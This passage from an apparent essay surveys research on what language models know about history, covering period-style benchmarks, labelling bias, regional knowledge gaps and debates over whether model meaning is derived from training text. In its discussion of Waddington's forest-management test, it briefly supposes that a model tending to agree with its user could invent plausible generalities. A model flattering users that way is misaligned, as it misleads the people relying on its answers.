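The researchers also replaced all four-digit years, removed phrases such as "Anno Domini" and reran four of the models. The slopes hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the models probably apply a present-day assumption about climate instead of working out when a passage was written. This doesn't quite follow, because a model that made the same assumption about every passage should be off by about the same amount in every balanced period. A bias that grows with the year requires some clue to the date, and archaic spellings such as "schney" for "Schnee" (snow) remained in the text. The models may have inferred the period from the language and added what they had learned about its climate, although the index already allows for a historical baseline.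 Creanga and Dinu mention two other possible causes, changes in the meaning of weather words and the difficulty of reading older text. Nobody has yet checked whether people make the same mistake.

### Writing as someone else would have written

Anachronism is harder to measure in prose than in ratings. In a 2025 study, Underwood and colleagues asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A model trained to date texts placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century, and giving GPT-4o twenty period examples worked no better than giving it one. The team then trained a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, on period answers to questions about subjects that people understood differently at the time. One was beriberi, which many then blamed on a fungus. Experts saw four unlabelled answers to each question and tried to pick the authentic one. They chose the authentic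 answer 56% of the time, the specially trained model's answer 30% of the time, and an answer from one of two ordinary models 14% of the time.

Models have improved greatly since then. *Chronologic*, the benchmark that measured talkie's dating errors, has 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as a theosophical magazine of 1903. GPT-4o scored 19.6 out of 100 for matching the style of the requested date, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3 without any special training. The 2025 finding that instructions cannot produce period style is therefore out of date, at least as measured by an automatic dating test.

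Scores for content are more mixed:

| Model | Knowledge | Writing in period |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.2 | 60.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 71.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.4 | 66.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 26.0 |
| Talkie, chat version | 22.6 | 32.9 |

The two columns are not quite comparable, because an average authentic period passage scores 90 on the writing scale. The best models therefore score about 18 points below that.

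Talkie does badly here but leads on the benchmark's other measure, likelihood. Researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to the authentic answer and to wrong or anachronistic alternatives, without having it write anything. On fill-in-the-gap passages, talkie's base model rated the authentic text most probable 39.5% of the time, against 18.2% for its twin trained on the modern web. Small differences in wording add up over a long answer. An 1888 medical textbook has the sentence "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke", whereas a present-day model calls the heartbeat the "primary driver" of blood flow, a phrase that was rare before 1960. A model trained on recent text will tend to assign the second version a higher probability even if it has learned the physiology behind both.

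Free answers require other abilities, since the model has to follow complicated instructions and needs to produce only one suitable passage, perhaps after long reasoning. Talkie is small and has limited training in following instructions, so its good sense of what was probable in 1900 does not help it much. The likelihood score is more relevant for a historian who wants to know how likely a remark was in 1880 and in 1910. But *Chronologic* finds that no model is yet good enough for this purpose, and likelihood is difficult to measure in commercial models.

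The best models' remaining fault is that they caricature the past. When GPT-6 is told to write something from 1884, the dating model usually places the result within four years of that date. But *Chronologic* reports that recent models exaggerate whatever differs most from present-day manners. Their nineteenth-century characters say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real novels of the period would not, and their women are excessively pious. Older models also write with hindsight. When asked what an American army engineer would have written in 1861 about whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones, GPT-4o answered that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". This answer, which assumes an outcome that was still in doubt, scored 16 out of 100.

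Models are better at recognizing such faults than at avoiding them. When researchers showed each reasoning model the authentic answer next to one of its own poor answers, the model picked the authentic one 71% to 84% of the time. The models have evidently learned more about the period than they use when they write.

A Claude model judged the answers, so the benchmark leaves out Anthropic's models. To check the scoring system, six people compared 90 pairs of answers. They agreed with each other 66.7% of the time and with the system 68.9% of the time, so the system is about as reliable as a human reader on what is a hard task. The sources are mostly published works by educated people, and two-thirds of the questions date from after 1880. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can reproduce how a labourer of 1840 would have spoken.

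### Labelling errors that bias a result

Historians also use models to label more documents than anyone could read. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, show how errors in such labels can distort a finding. They took records of 3,271 taxpayers in Stockholm in 1920, hid each person's recorded sex, and had a simple program guess it from their names. The program seldom labelled a man as a woman, but it labelled a third of the women as men. Labelling these women as men lowered the average income of the supposed men and made the gap between the sexes look smaller. Women typically earned about 56% less than men, but the program's guesses put the figure at about 51%.

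Language models make comparable errors on old texts. Johansen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the emotions in 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books, and its labels agreed with their own 94% of the time. Agreement can be high even when a model misses an emotion entirely. If only five paragraphs in a hundred express fear, a model that never reports fear is still right 95% of the time. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.69 for the emotions and 0.60 for irony. Johansen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove their own labels were better, although their close reading of two disputed paragraphs found that the model had missed the historical context and the rhetoric. They argue that such errors tend to vary with the period, language and complexity of a text. A change in the labels over time may therefore reflect a change in the model's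 accuracy rather than in the texts.

Their remedy is to have experts label a random sample as well. For a simple average, the correction is

corrected average = average of the model's labels − average error in the checked sample.

A similar correction for regressions, using the true sex of 326 randomly chosen taxpayers, brought the estimated income gap back to about 56%. The margin of error was 36% narrower than if the researchers had used those 326 people alone. A climate historian could do the same by having experts rate a random sample of passages from each century. The sample has to be random, because experts who check only the easy passages will underestimate the error. The method also needs a source that an expert can read. If the records are lost, researchers have to assume that the surviving ones resemble them, which is often doubtful because some records were more likely to survive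 than others.

### Regions with thin records

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024), was an early test of historical knowledge by region. It used Seshat, a databank in which researchers record features of past societies, with references. Each question names a society, a period and a feature such as writing, and the model has to say whether the feature was present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent. The seven models tested scored between 33.6% and 46%, where guessing would give 25%, on 36,000 data points covering some 600 societies.

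The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 49.2% on Latin America, 44.4% on Europe, 42.6% on sub-Saharan Africa and 38% on Oceania. Thin records could explain the low scores for Africa and Oceania, but not Europe's middling score. GPT-4 Turbo also scored higher on the period from 8000 to 6000 BCE (55.3%) than on the well-documented period since 1500 CE (38.7%). The researchers suggest that models perform better where there is little to know. The benchmark's questions come mostly from English-language scholarship, so it may understate the gap for societies studied in other languages.

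These models are now several generations old. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that, as of mid-2026, nobody had systematically compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on historical tasks. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson 2026) compared five history benchmarks and found that performance fell sharply from Western to global subjects and from multiple-choice to open questions.

Newer tests of general knowledge mostly find a similar regional pattern. In *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts drawn from Wikipedia, models of every family and size did worst on Africa and Asia. But in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the model Velvet-14B correctly answered 66% of the questions about Africa and 59% of those about Europe. Such averages are hard to interpret because the questions differ by continent, and some sets may be easier.

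*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking the same 100 questions, mostly on population and health, about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. It asked each one in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. If a model learned a fact but has trouble with Yoruba, it should answer correctly in English, but if it never learned the fact, it should fail in every language.

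In English, the eight models averaged about 50% on questions about the United States, 49% on the United Kingdom and 20% on Nigeria. In Yoruba, they averaged about 27% on the two Western countries and 11% on Nigeria. Scores therefore depended on both language and country, but language made less difference for Nigeria because the English scores were already low. Letting the models answer Nigerian-language questions in English changed the averages by less than two points. Two small models adapted to Nigerian languages did no better on Nigerian facts.

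The evidence does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that most of the Nigerian facts are missing from the models altogether, because the prompts told the models to give only the answer. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering can help models recover many Wikipedia facts that they have stored but cannot recall directly. Another weakness is that 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a single 2024 survey report. Afolabi and colleagues argue that the report's recency does not explain the poor results, since models did no better on the 2006 census, but only three questions cover that census.

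Their extension to all 54 African countries shows that the gap depends on the kind of fact. Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 97.7% of questions about politics and 95.8% of those about culture, but only 26% of those about official statistics. This is probably because many pages mention capitals and leaders in ordinary prose, whereas a fertility rate may appear only in a table inside a PDF. Models have difficulty with numbers for all countries, but the results for Britain and America show that this only partly explains the low score.

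*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from local exams, covering 91 languages and 86 countries. It separated regional facts that major English reference works document, such as famous historical events, from those found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and local historical figures. Four leading commercial models scored 14.5 points lower on the facts found mainly in local sources than on the facts documented in English. The distinction is rough, since GPT-5.5 assigned the categories and human annotators agreed with it 76% of the time.

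These four models scored 4 to 10 points higher on regional questions in the original language than in English translation. The apparent conflict with the Yoruba results may arise because many of the exam's languages have far more text online than Yoruba does, and because a machine translation may lose the local term that a model needs to recall the fact. Testing a model in only one language could therefore understate its knowledge.

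Romanou and colleagues also looked for questions they call knowledge-dark, on which 23 models together did no better than chance in either language. These made up 13.6% of the regional questions and more than 30% in a few countries. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares. The researchers take such facts to be absent from current models. That is plausible for most of them, but a question with a wrong answer key would give the same result, and one strong model might know a fact that the other 22 do not.

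### Left out or never learned

A model can also leave out facts it has learned. In June 2025 the historian Lorna Waddington asked four leading models to explain effective forest management. *The Presence of Absence* (Waddington, 2026) reports that all four gave detailed answers but omitted Indigenous practices, which mainstream environmental scholarship documents extensively. When she asked about the omission, every model apologized and supplied the missing material. A newer model she tested in March 2026 gave the same result.

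The missing material was evidently available to the models, which suggests that they omitted it by default. If most texts about forest management describe commercial forestry, a model will usually describe it too, especially at a low temperature. Post-training that favours short, conventional answers could have the same effect.

The test is very small, with one topic and five models, and Waddington does not say how often she repeated the prompt. The follow-up question, why Indigenous practice is missing, gives the model its topic, so a model that tends to agree with its user could produce plausible generalities without having stored much about it. The omission is also hard to interpret, because no short answer can cover everything and a forester might have left out the same things.

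*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) gives better evidence of omission by default. It compared questions in a local language that did not name a culture with English questions that did. Models answered better when the culture was named, but adding one culturally relevant word to the local-language questions greatly reduced the difference. One word could hardly have supplied the answers, so the models probably already had the knowledge. The paper also found that naming the culture made the answers more stereotyped, so prompts that bring out neglected knowledge may also bring out stereotypes. *Location Not Found* (2026) tests a related default, which country models assume when a question about something like mains voltage does not name one.

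A larger version of Waddington's test could distinguish omission from absence in four steps:

1. Ask the open question many times in new sessions and count how often Indigenous practice appears.
2. Ask what other approaches exist, without naming any.
3. Ask specific questions whose answers are not in the prompt, such as when and why a certain people burned undergrowth. Include some questions about invented practices to catch a model that agrees with anything.
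4. If the model fails, let it reason first, try another language, offer several possible answers or give it the opening of a document that states the fact.

If a model rarely mentions the subject at the first step but answers the specific questions correctly, it can supply the information but omits it by default. Failure at every step suggests that the fact is absent from the weights, though another prompt might still elicit it. With an open training corpus, researchers can also check whether any document states the fact.

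Many omissions will be partly one and partly the other. Suppose that specialists list 100 facts about commercial forestry and 100 about Indigenous forestry. Specific questions show that a model has stored 90 of the first and 80 of the second, but its open answers mention 45 and 4. Then

facts mentioned = facts stored × share of stored facts mentioned.

| | Stored | Share of stored facts mentioned | Mentioned |
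|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial forestry | 90 | 50% | 45 |
| Indigenous forestry | 80 | 5% | 4 |

In this invented case, the model mentions about eleven times as many facts about commercial forestry. It has stored only 1.1 times as many but is ten times as likely to mention each one, so nearly all of the difference comes from what it mentions by default.

A model's explanation of its answer cannot replace such a test. After a second challenge, one of Waddington's models generated the explanation that it had "defaulted to a conventional Western forestry framework". That may be true, but historians and anthropologists have written a great deal about archival silences and Western bias, and the training corpora presumably include much of it. A model can therefore produce this self-criticism as it would any other familiar argument, without access to what caused its answer. Waddington regards models'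 accounts of their failures as no more reliable than their other outputs.

This scholarship can still improve answers. A model trained on it can produce a warning that most surviving records of enslaved Cubans are state records, even if it has stored none of them. It may also have learned about people whom historians recovered from neglected sources, as Trouillot did with the forgotten colonel. But texts that describe gaps in the archive rarely supply the missing information.

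The distinction also affects the remedy. A user who wants Indigenous forestry in the answer can ask for it, and a developer can train a model to consider more than one tradition without being asked. Asking again is unlikely to help much with Nigerian statistics, so Afolabi and colleagues recommend that models retrieve the figures from official tables.

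## The argument that model knowledge is only derived from its texts

A model trained without Nigeria's official statistics cannot recall them, and a model trained on a doubtful birthday repeats it. Some philosophers and computer scientists draw a general conclusion from such cases, which is that a language model only passes on what people wrote. The strongest version of their argument has four steps:

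1. Training gives a model text, never the things that the text is about.
2. Training compresses the text and loses much of it.
3. Any meaning or evidence in the model's output therefore comes from the people who wrote the text.
4. So the output can't tell us anything about the world that the text does not already say.

### Only text goes in

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller 2020) gives the best-known defence of the first step. It distinguishes form, the observable part of language such as marks on a page, from meaning, which links form to something outside language. It defines meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, what a speaker wants to convey by it. Understanding means working out i from e. A system that receives only the expressions has nothing from which to learn the pairing.

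Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and, without ever seeing the islands, learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to answer similar messages that way. Then a bear chases A, who has only sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has no idea what a stick or a bear is and cannot help. Bender and Koller put a similar plea to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

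The octopus example supports two claims. The first is that a system trained on form will eventually reveal that it is only imitating. This claim has not held up well, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Their training texts include wilderness manuals, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people chatting. Bender and Koller also expected that the octopus would need to memorize infinitely many replies, but a system that generalizes doesn't need to. The second claim is that even a perfect imitator would not have learned what the words mean, and good advice about bears does not refute it.

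Bender and Koller's argument also applies only to pure form, which is hard to find in practice. They say that a model trained on Java programs could not learn to run them, because the code doesn't show what the programs do. But public code contains unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that these tests provide partial grounding, but only for a learner whose developers have equipped it to recognize them. Grounding here means a connection between language and something outside it. Post-training that requires programs to pass tests supplies this connection directly.

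Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on contact with objects. "Justice" has a meaning but no object to point at. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, so nobody learns the concept by surveying all possible stamps. They argue that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts, which they call its conceptual role. A stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered. Bender and Koller's octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, which is part of the concept's role, but it may know much of the rest.

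They argue that a model can learn these roles from text because human concepts helped produce the text, just as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They cite experiments in which models trained on text recovered much of the arrangement of colours, with red closer to orange than to green, and could match their colour words to real colours after a few examples.

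Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally coherent, so something besides coherence has to explain why a model's network fits our world rather than another. The obvious explanation is that people who dealt with this world wrote the texts, but that means the model is connected to the world through what those people wrote. Piantadosi and Hill therefore have a good answer to the claim that models learn no meaning, but a weaker one to the claim that they learn it second-hand. Researchers were divided on the issue even before ChatGPT. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

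### A blurred copy

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), opens with an error that workers at a German construction company noticed in a photocopied floor plan in 2013. The three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled each of them 14.13. To save space, the Xerox machine had stored one image for several patches that looked alike. The wrong numbers were harder to notice because they were sharp rather than blurred.

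Chiang compares a language model to a copy of the web compressed to a hundredth of its size. Such a copy keeps the gist but loses the exact words, and software fills the gaps with plausible material. This explains why models hallucinate, or present plausible false statements as fact. Chiang thinks it also explains why they seem intelligent. If ChatGPT quoted web pages word for word, we would consider it a slightly better search engine, but because it paraphrases, it resembles a student who has understood the reading.

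Chiang's own discussion of arithmetic shows why compression need not limit a model to its texts. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, which can also do sums that were never in the file. Chiang thought GPT-3 had not worked out these rules, since its accuracy fell to 10% on five-digit numbers. Later models add such numbers reliably, so this evidence no longer supports him.

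He also proposed a test of the comparison with lossy compression, which would no longer apply if companies became willing to train new models on the output of old ones. He suspected that this would take a major breakthrough. Developers now do it routinely. For example, talkie's developers finished its training on selected conversations with Claude. The test is not quite decisive, because selecting the good outputs adds information that the old model did not supply.

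In a broader version of the idea, the psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a cultural technology, like writing, print and libraries, because they give people access to what others have learned. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) also compares them to markets and bureaucracies, which condense information as well as pass it on. A price, for example, summarizes many facts about production that no buyer needs to know. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is in effect drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. The paper contrasts the models with people and other animals, who perceive a changing world, act on it and revise their ideas.

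One of its co-authors, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), explains the mechanism in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs*. A prompt restricts the model's probabilities to texts that begin with that prompt. Because most prompts never occurred in the corpus, the model has to treat different-looking contexts as similar, which statisticians call smoothing. Smoothing makes new answers possible by letting the model respond sensibly to new prompts, but it also loses some distinctions that were in the texts.

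Farrell and colleagues describe the summaries that markets and bureaucracies produce as lossy, which they define as "incomplete, selective, and uninvertible". A summary is uninvertible if nobody can recover the original from it. The average area of the three rooms in the floor plan is

(14.13 + 21.11 + 17.42) / 3 ≈ 17.55 square metres,

and countless other floor plans have the same average. Likewise, a model that gives a date a probability of 90% may have learned it from nine independent records out of ten, or from one mistake that people copied many times. The probability alone cannot tell us which.

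But the figure 17.55 does not appear on the floor plan. A summary can lose most of the original and still state something the original does not. Farrell and colleagues accept this, since they write that prices and statistics "both depend on and go beyond" what individual people know. They also suggest that models could find patterns in human culture that no individual can see. Their view supports the second and third steps of the argument, but not the fourth.

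### Derivative meaning

The third step needs an account of how the output could get its meaning from the model's training texts. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) provide one in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They examine the view that models are cultural technologies and not agents, which they call bibliotechnism (hereafter "the library view").

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. It has basic meaning, which by definition only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. The same word in a printed copy of the biography has derivative meaning, because a causal chain connects it to what the biographer wrote. If a page falls out of the book into a faulty photocopier that starts by accident, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because nobody has to supervise the chain. On the library view, a model can produce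 only derivative meaning.

This is easy to accept for copies, but models often write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach the problem through simpler programs:

- **A unigram model** picks single words from the corpus at random and copies them. Each word keeps its meaning, but the string as a whole has none. If the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", this is a fluke, like a sentence that the wind draws in sand. The words lack what the paper calls glue.
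- **A bigram model** chooses each word by looking only at the one before. In "Shakespeare wrote plays", it picks "plays" because of "wrote", without regard to "Shakespeare". The paper treats this as a borderline case and doubts that longer sentences made this way mean anything.
- **An n-gram model with a very large n** chooses each word by looking at, say, the previous 999. In practice it copies whole passages, so their meaning survives as it would in a photocopier.

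A program could take a sentence and replace each name with another from its corpus. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false and probably new, but it clearly means something. The words come from earlier texts, and the program reliably preserves the original sentence's structure. So a new sentence can have derivative meaning if the process that made it preserves the right general feature of its sources.

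Lederman and Mahowald propose that, for language models, that feature is intelligibility. It cannot be grammar, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. As a rough test, they ask whether a model would produce intelligible text if trained on intelligible text, and gibberish if trained on gibberish. Modern models seem to pass both parts of the test.

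This test is much weaker than the model link in the tracking account of knowledge, because the output has to depend only on whether the texts make sense, not on what they say about a particular fact. The false sentence "Shakespeare was born in 2023" passes easily. Derivative meaning is therefore not evidence of knowledge, and new sentences are not evidence against the library view. The comparison with a photocopier becomes strained, however, because a photocopier reproduces words already combined on the page, whereas a language model has to combine words in ways that nobody has checked for sense.

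### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a harder problem for the library view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. The model described "Marion Starlight", who belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably no text in the corpus uses it for him, so the reference cannot come from an earlier use.

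In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and discusses them. Here even the things named are new. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this but did not test it systematically.

The simplest explanation of the first example is that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a view associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, that could be enough for the model to have had this intention. The view holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it, and assuming that it is rational, explains its behaviour well. We say that someone bought coffee because they wanted it, since an explanation in terms of cells would be far more complicated and hardly more accurate. We do not attribute a desire to a falling apple,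 because gravity is just as simple an explanation and predicts more.

If interpretationism is true, success with new names is direct evidence that models have intentions. Even someone who only thinks it might be true should become somewhat more confident that they do. Suppose you give interpretationism a probability of 30%. Suppose also that, if it is true, the new names raise the probability that models have intentions from 40% to 70%, and that they make no difference otherwise. Your overall probability then rises by

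0.3 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.09,

or nine percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they show how the argument can have some force for people who doubt its main premise.

A defender of the library view can look for a human intention elsewhere. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities and find a difficulty with each.

| Whose intention gives the new name its reference? | Difficulty |
|---|---|
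| People who rated the model's answers in post-training | Models without such training can probably do the task too |
| The developers, as a thermometer's maker decides what its numbers mean | The same model would seem to mean as much if its developers had wanted it only for measuring the probability of sentences |
| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process could produce the same prompt by chance |
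| The reader | A reader would understand a sentence that the wind drew in sand equally well |

They regard the reader's intentions as the most promising option. A defender could also deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, but would then have to say that an apparently meaningful text is meaningless.

Another reply extends Lederman and Mahowald's own account of new sentences to new names. Novels, riddles and geometry textbooks constantly introduce new names, so a model can learn the practice of naming from them as well as the names. Responding to the prompt requires this practice. A new name could then be derivative in the same way as a new sentence. Lederman and Mahowald would object that each such extension complicates the library view, while the explanation by intention stays simple.

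Shalizi denies that models have any beliefs or goals, and says that a prompt to act as an agent only selects the kind of text that would follow a description of one. An interpretationist can accept this account of the mechanism and still attribute intentions to the model, because people have intentions even though physics describes everything that happens in their brains. A defender of Shalizi's view has to reject interpretationism or show that attributing intentions to a model predicts its behaviour badly.

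The Starlight answer gives some reason to suspect the latter. It credits her with a famous pamphlet on the rights of the third estate, which fits the Abbé Sieyès, the author of *What Is the Third Estate?*, better than Robespierre. The model may have meant Robespierre and made a mistake, but it could also have produced this mixture by piecing together a typical revolutionary. To find out, researchers could stop the description early, while it still fits several people, and have the model continue it many times. If the model has already settled on one person, the continuations should all describe that person. A model that reasons before answering could choose the person in its reasoning, which would make it more plausible to attribute an intention to it.

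### How a model's words could be about the world

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) argues that a word can refer to something even if its user has had no contact with the thing and is badly wrong about it. In the paper's example, a student named Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. By contrast, if ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, it would not refer to anyone.

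Luke differs from the ants because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. This applies externalism, the view of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam that reference depends on factors outside the speaker's head. Putnam's example is a speaker who cannot tell an elm from a beech but still refers to elms by "elm", because other people can. The words in a model's training texts have the same kind of history. Bender and Koller's octopus might therefore use "coconut" to refer to coconuts even if it could never pick one out.

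Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to settle whether a model belongs to a speech community as Luke does. Belonging may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do, which young children presumably have and ants do not. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that although externalism shows that someone can intend to refer to a thing without knowing its nature, it does not follow that reference requires no intention. Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) denies an earlier premise of Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, that a word's history generally determines what it refers to.

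Mandelkern and Linzen explain how a model's words could be about Peano by tracing them back to people who wrote about him. If they are right, this answers the octopus argument. But the model still depends on its texts, so their account is compatible with the library view.

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a connection that belongs to the model itself. They argue that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so through evolution or learning. The function provides a standard by which the state can be correct or mistaken. Smoke carries information about fire but has no such function, so it can't be mistaken. Certain neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent the scene if they fire when no edge is there.

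In their view, human feedback can give a language model a similar standard. If raters reward true answers, training favours internal states that carry information about the world, and those states acquire the function of carrying it. They argue that adding cameras or a body would not be enough. They imagine a model trained to predict recordings from implants that capture everything millions of people see, hear and do. It would connect words with sights and movements, but, like a language model, it would learn only from records of people's interactions with the world.

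Lederman and Mahowald object that base models, which are trained without feedback, also produce meaningful text. Raters are also an imperfect link to the world, since they may reward agreeable answers and often check facts against other texts. The account works better for tasks with results that a machine can check, such as programming, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it.

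### Three claims that are often run together

The conclusion that a model only passes on what people wrote combines three claims:

- **Derived meaning:** the output has meaning only because people meant something by earlier texts.
- **Derived evidence:** any support for the output comes from what people observed and recorded.
- **Limited content:** the output contains no information about the world that the texts do not state.

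The argument treats limited content as a consequence of the other two, but the claims can come apart.

| Example | Derived meaning | Derived evidence | Limited content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photocopied page of a biography | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A reading on a digital thermometer | Yes | No | No |
| Corney's finding about Shakespeare's birthday | No | Yes | No |
| An average that a program computes from a floor plan | Yes | Yes | No |

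A thermometer's maker decides what its digits mean, but the thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought about. Corney traced Shakespeare's birthday to a 1773 footnote using only old books and papers, none of which identified the footnote as the earliest printed source. The averaging program is the decisive case because the meaning of its result and the evidence for it are both derived, yet the result appears nowhere in the source.

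The average can be new information even though the floor plan implies it, just as a theorem can be new even though the axioms imply it. Evidence can also support conclusions without guaranteeing them. For example, the estimate that at least 372 medieval romances and heroic tales are lost used only counts of surviving manuscripts as evidence, but it also depends on an assumption about how copies survive. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models can draw conclusions much harder than an average, because the origin of their evidence doesn't settle the question.

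People, too, learn most of their facts from others. Nobody alive saw Shakespeare's baptism, and few people have measured the boiling point of ethanol. You learned even your own date of birth from your parents or a certificate. If derived evidence ruled out knowledge, we would know very little. *What Large Language Models Know* (2024) nevertheless argues that a model's true statements are true by accident, because its design captures how words relate to one another but not to things. A thermometer has no concept of temperature either, but its readings are not accidents. A true output is not an accident if it depends on the fact, as a model's date for Shakespeare's baptism does.

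A weaker form of the fourth step holds, since no reasoning from texts can recover a fact that left no trace in them. A historian in a library has the same limit, but can gather new evidence by searching an uncatalogued archive or excavating a building. A base model can't gather new evidence, but a model with search tools or laboratory instruments sometimes can, and its evidence then no longer comes only from what people had already written.

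## What models work out that no training text states

The average room size on a floor plan is new information, but working it out takes only simple arithmetic. A language model could go further beyond its training texts in several ways. It could combine many unreliable texts into an answer more reliable than any of them. It could infer a pattern that explains the texts even though none of them mentions it. Or it could obtain evidence that the texts don't contain, for example by running a program.

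### Pooling unreliable sources

Suppose that eleven sources each state whether a battle took place in spring or in autumn, and that each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(11, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 92%,

where the sum runs over k from 6 to 11 and C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k sources are right. If ten of the sources copied the eleventh, they are all right or all wrong together, and the majority is right only 70% of the time.

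A language model can hold this kind of vote without being designed to, because at a low temperature it tends to give the most common answer in its corpus. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in an idealized setting, a model needs a low temperature to outperform the best expert in its training data on average. Without it, the model in effect imitates an expert picked at random.

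A chess experiment tested whether models can outperform the players they learn from. Three small models, each with 50 million weights, trained on games from the website Lichess, written as lists of moves. The first saw only games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500, where a higher rating means a stronger player. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature near zero, the first two reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from, but the third did not surpass its players.

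Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the first model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly until one blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move is often a good one. Stronger players' moves varied less, which may explain why the third model failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like an erratic player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not play like an erratic player rated 2000. They add that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

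Pooling improves reliability more than it adds content, since at least six of the eleven sources already give the majority's answer. The improvement also depends on the sources' errors being independent, and in archives they often aren't. Suppose censorship, for example, makes every source wrong on 20% of questions, and each source is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each source is still right 70% of the time overall, because 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. But the majority is right only about 80% of the time, whether there are eleven sources or a thousand.

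If each of eleven sources has a 30% chance of being right on a question, the majority is right 8% of the time, so pooling makes the answer worse. Pooling also cannot supply information that all the sources omit. A vote can correct a name that eleven prison clerks misspell in eleven ways, but it cannot recover how Candelario Villafaña grew his tobacco, because none of the clerks had any reason to record it.

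### A board, a map and a hidden city

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move turns over any opposing discs it traps in a line, so the colour of a square can depend on the whole game so far. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games. Each game was only a list of the squares played, with no board, colours or rules.

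Othello-GPT's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another version without games that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was only 0.02% on games it had never seen.

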